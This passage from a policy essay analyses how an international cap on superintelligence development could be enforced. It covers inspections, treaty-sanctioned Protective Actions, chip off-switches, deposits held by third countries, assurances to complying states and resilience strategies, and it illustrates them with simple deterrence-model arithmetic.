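The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, far more than the three Khrushchev offered in 1963. Both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection have to approve the team. If everyone cooperates, the steps before an inspection might take a week or two. In the fast breakout, cutting the rival's decision time from a month to two weeks would let a cyberattack take effect just as the violator finished.

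If the violator is the United States or China, it can block every step between questioning and the use of force. The other power could still impose its own sanctions, and under the draft it is expected to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before a Protective Action. But the draft makes an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", which would cover almost any fast breakout.

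The attacker in a Protective Action needs credible evidence, may do only what is necessary and proportionate, and can't use the breach as an excuse to take territory or change a government. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council then reviews the action, but that review presumably needs consensus too, so an attacker on the council could block a finding against itself.

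Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties often leave such threats unstated. They state theirs because they think deterrence works better when everyone understands the incentives, and because it lets them write down limits. The signatories also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. A country that has just been attacked is unlikely to keep that promise, but the clause could still matter because other countries would be agreeing in advance not to impose sanctions on the attacker. In the deterrence model, that lowers the punisher's direct cost, C, but does little to reduce the risk of war.

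A country that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still take Protective Actions against it. These rules make a legal breakout nearly impossible, but they also prevent an injured state from legally matching a violator. That state would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and bombing, or break the treaty itself.

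### Switching off a breach without an attack

Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's declared data centers, or put important chips in third countries. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss similar devices as a way to back up an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. These devices could also help enforce a cap.

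| Device | How it would stop or punish a breach | Who could defeat it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint off-switches | Either country can permanently shut down the other's declared chips | The owner, by tampering with chips in its own building | No |
| Shared licenses | Chips stop working unless several countries keep approving them | A country that makes chips without the lock | No, and secure hardware may be several years away |
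| Inspectors with control of the power | Someone on site turns off the electricity | The host's police | The switches do, but no agreement lets foreign inspectors use them |
| Chips in a third country | The host seizes or destroys them | The owner, by force or by putting pressure on the host | Partly, since companies already rent chips abroad |
| Money held by a third party | The violator loses its deposit | A violator rich enough not to care | Only for other purposes, such as business deals |

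None of these devices affects a secret data center. They would work best against a state that misused declared chips and hoped nobody would notice. The simplest option is to station inspectors at the power switch. A determined government could throw them out in minutes, but doing so would reveal its breach. In the deterrence model, that raises q even if the device fails to stop the training run.

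Off-switches would require a lot of trust, but countries would want them because they don't trust each other. Either country could use its switch in a crisis that had nothing to do with AI, such as a war over Taiwan, and shut down chips that the other's banks and hospitals depended on. If both feared this, each would want to use its switch first. A thief who stole the codes could also shut down the chips. Patell and Guest also point out that an unofficial off-switch may already exist, because hackers such as Volt Typhoon, who have broken into American infrastructure, might be able to cut the power to military data centers.

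Shared licenses resemble snapback because the chips stop working if the other countries do nothing. The licenses would have to cover new chips, since current ones aren't secure enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that the protections on today's chips could withstand a government trying to break them, and owners can decline to install an update that adds tracking.

A working switch would be a very credible threat, perhaps too credible. Suppose pressing it prevents 90 percent of a harm of 100, with a direct cost of 1 and a 0.1 percent risk of a war costing 1,000. The rival should then press it whenever it thinks the chance of a breakout is above about 2 percent. In the earlier examples the ordinary chance was 5 percent a year, so the rival would press it without any alarm. If the rival had to pay 50 in compensation for each mistaken shutdown, it would need to be at least 37 percent sure of a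 breakout. It would then respond to alarms from the strict monitoring system, which are right about 76 percent of the time, and ignore those from the sensitive one, which are right about 32 percent of the time.

Compensation is practical only if the owner can turn the chips back on. Scher and colleagues describe shutting chips down permanently, which would make a mistake about as expensive as a successful air strike. Patell and Guest consider locking equipment for a fixed period.

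Patell and Guest also consider removing the human decision, so that a detected violation automatically locks or destroys the violator's assets. This would prevent the punisher from backing down, but an automatic switch connected to the sensitive monitoring system would punish an innocent country about once a decade. An enemy might also fake the evidence that triggers it. Snapback had a safeguard against mistakes, because the Security Council could vote to stop it. Patell and Guest are unsure whether an automatic device should have one, since a powerful violator might use it to escape punishment.

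### Chips and money as hostages

Keeping chips in another country avoids some of these problems. In Patell and Guest's version, the owner would use the chips remotely for ordinary work, and the host could seize or destroy them if the owner broke its promise. The owner would never need the chips back, which matters because a state that got its deposit back on a fixed date could wait until then and cheat the next day.

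The host would need to be strong enough to resist pressure from the owner and neutral enough for the rival to trust, and few countries are both. The Gulf states have the money and electricity for such data centers, but Iran's attacks in 2026 showed that a third party could destroy the deposited chips. A state with very advanced AI might also take its chips back by force, though it would have to act before the host could wreck them.

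A deposit can be larger than any fine a court could collect, but the amount needed to deter a breach is discouragingly large. Suppose a breach is worth 100, the chance of detecting it is 90 percent, and the chance that the holder then keeps the deposit is also 90 percent. The deposit alone must be above 123 to deter the breach. If it is combined with the covert sabotage from the earlier example, the deposit must still be above 83. If the violator expects the breach to be worth 1,000, the deposit alone must be above 1,230.

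Patell and Guest add that a sum that seems enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. They suggest depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. A government seems very unlikely to give up superintelligence to keep such artifacts, but the risk of losing them might make it hesitate over a small breach.

The rival should not receive a forfeited deposit itself. If it did, every accusation would be a chance to make money.

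### Why compliance has to be safe

Threats work only if the target expects better treatment if it complies. Patell and Guest, following Schelling, say deterrence requires both a credible threat against a state that breaks the rules and credible restraint toward one that keeps them.

The Iran nuclear deal was much better at threatening Iran with punishment than at assuring it of sanctions relief. Any remaining party could bring back UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but when the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran had no comparable way to make it restore sanctions relief. Iran could only complain or stop complying itself. Iranian officials later argued that the Europeans had also failed to deliver the promised economic benefits. This was partly an excuse, since by 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. But any government negotiating an AI cap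 with the United States will remember that a new president left the Iran deal and punished Iran anyway.

Every threat in the deterrence model is weaker if a state doubts that compliance will bring the promised benefit or spare it from punishment. Suppose a breach is worth 100 to the state and complying with the cap is worth 20. An expected loss of 80 is then enough to deter the breach. If the state sees only an even chance of receiving the benefit, the required loss rises to 90. If it expects sanctions or bombing whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to comply.

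A cap could reduce these doubts by giving both sides something to withdraw. If the United States stopped supplying chips it had promised, China's duty to admit extra inspectors could lapse. Dividing the exchange into smaller steps would also make it less tempting for either side to take a benefit early and leave.

A state that has broken the cap also needs a way to end the retaliation by complying again, or it has little reason to stop its violation. The MIRI draft requires an attacker to stop once inspectors verify that the violator has surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips. This condition is sensible because inspectors can confirm that chips were destroyed much more easily than they can confirm that a model was deleted. If copies of the forbidden model survive, however, the attacker may decide that the danger has not passed.

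### Promising not to dominate

A state might break a cap, or attack a rival's AI project, mainly because it fears what the rival would do with superintelligence. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reduce that fear by promising restraint. They see two main obstacles. The gains from dominance could exceed any penalty for breaking the promise, and American intentions could change under a new president or as power became available.

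Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive government would have even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful one, so both would pay. Penalties for breaking a promise are better in principle, but in Patell and Guest's basic model they have to be at least as large as the gain from dominance. If that gain is 1,000 and the country would lose only 50 from damage to its reputation, its promise isn't very credible.

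The problem becomes easier if the rival is unsure about the danger, because American assurances can then prevent an attack without being fully convincing. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI could bring dominance at all, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use its power to destroy its rivals' independence. The overall chance of losing its independence is 10 percent. If that loss would do it 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 100, so an attack that removed the danger but did the rival 55 units of harm would be worthwhile. If American assurances cut the last chance to 20 percent, the expected harm would drop to 50, and the rival would hold back.

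Patell and Guest therefore propose several modest measures at once. The United States could give Congress more say before a first strike, tighten oversight of secret weapons programs, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Each measure has gaps. An earlier war powers bill defined a significant conflict partly as a combat operation lasting more than a week, which might not cover a quick attack planned by AI. Developers can't yet make models follow such documents reliably, and someone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to remove its restrictions.

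One possible arrangement is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A machine in the weapon would have to detect an attack correctly, even though both sides would have reasons to deceive it. A missile that disables itself over a particular country is more realistic, since it only has to detect its own location.

The main objection to promises of restraint is that they are hardest to believe just before one country gains overwhelming power, when its rival most needs reassurance. They also don't address the risk of losing control of AI. China might trust every American promise and still fear a superintelligence that the Americans couldn't control.

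### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI progress. His proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, also includes better intelligence, continued investment so that neither falls far behind, and a broad effort to protect society from AI-enabled attacks. If neither country could gain a large lead and both could survive an attack, a breach would bring less advantage and cause less fear.

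Mazarr's strategy is an alternative to a cap, and parts of it would conflict with one. A general promise not to attack AI projects would rule out force against a violator. The two countries could limit the promise to projects that stay within the cap, which would also give a complying state the assurance it needs. His advice to hide and disperse AI infrastructure is harder to reconcile with inspections. Keeping the locations of data centers secret can protect them from missiles, but it would also give rivals good reason to suspect a breach.

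Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He also concedes that his approach could fail if progress toward superintelligence reached a single threshold that made one side fear defeat, but he thinks a gradual transition is much more likely.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) puts more weight on surviving whatever happens. It recommends making American AI more resilient and developing defenses against new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. It was inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to survive a rival's temporary lead has less reason to attack first.

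Resilience can also weaken the threats that support a cap. In the deterrence model, the strong response prevents 90 percent of a harm of 80, or 72, at an expected cost of 55. If resilience halves the harm to 40 and the violator's gain from 100 to 50, the same response prevents only 36 of harm, which is less than its cost. The punisher therefore does nothing, and the violator can take the 50 safely. Without retaliation, a benefit of 20 from compliance would deter the breach only if resilience cut the gain to below 20. A country that has protected its own AI industry from attack is also harder to punish if it later breaks the cap.

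Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience can go that far. Some AI-enabled weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to use and extremely difficult to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually have the advantage, AI that can attack computer networks may arrive before defenders finish repairing them. Resilience would protect even less against a superintelligence that escaped control.

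Partial resilience could still help to enforce a cap, because breakout time gets longer if other states can survive a larger lead. In the fast breakout, the rival's cyberattack comes two weeks too late. If resilience lengthened the breakout time from three months to six, the rival would have two and a half months left to see whether the cyberattack had worked before considering missiles.
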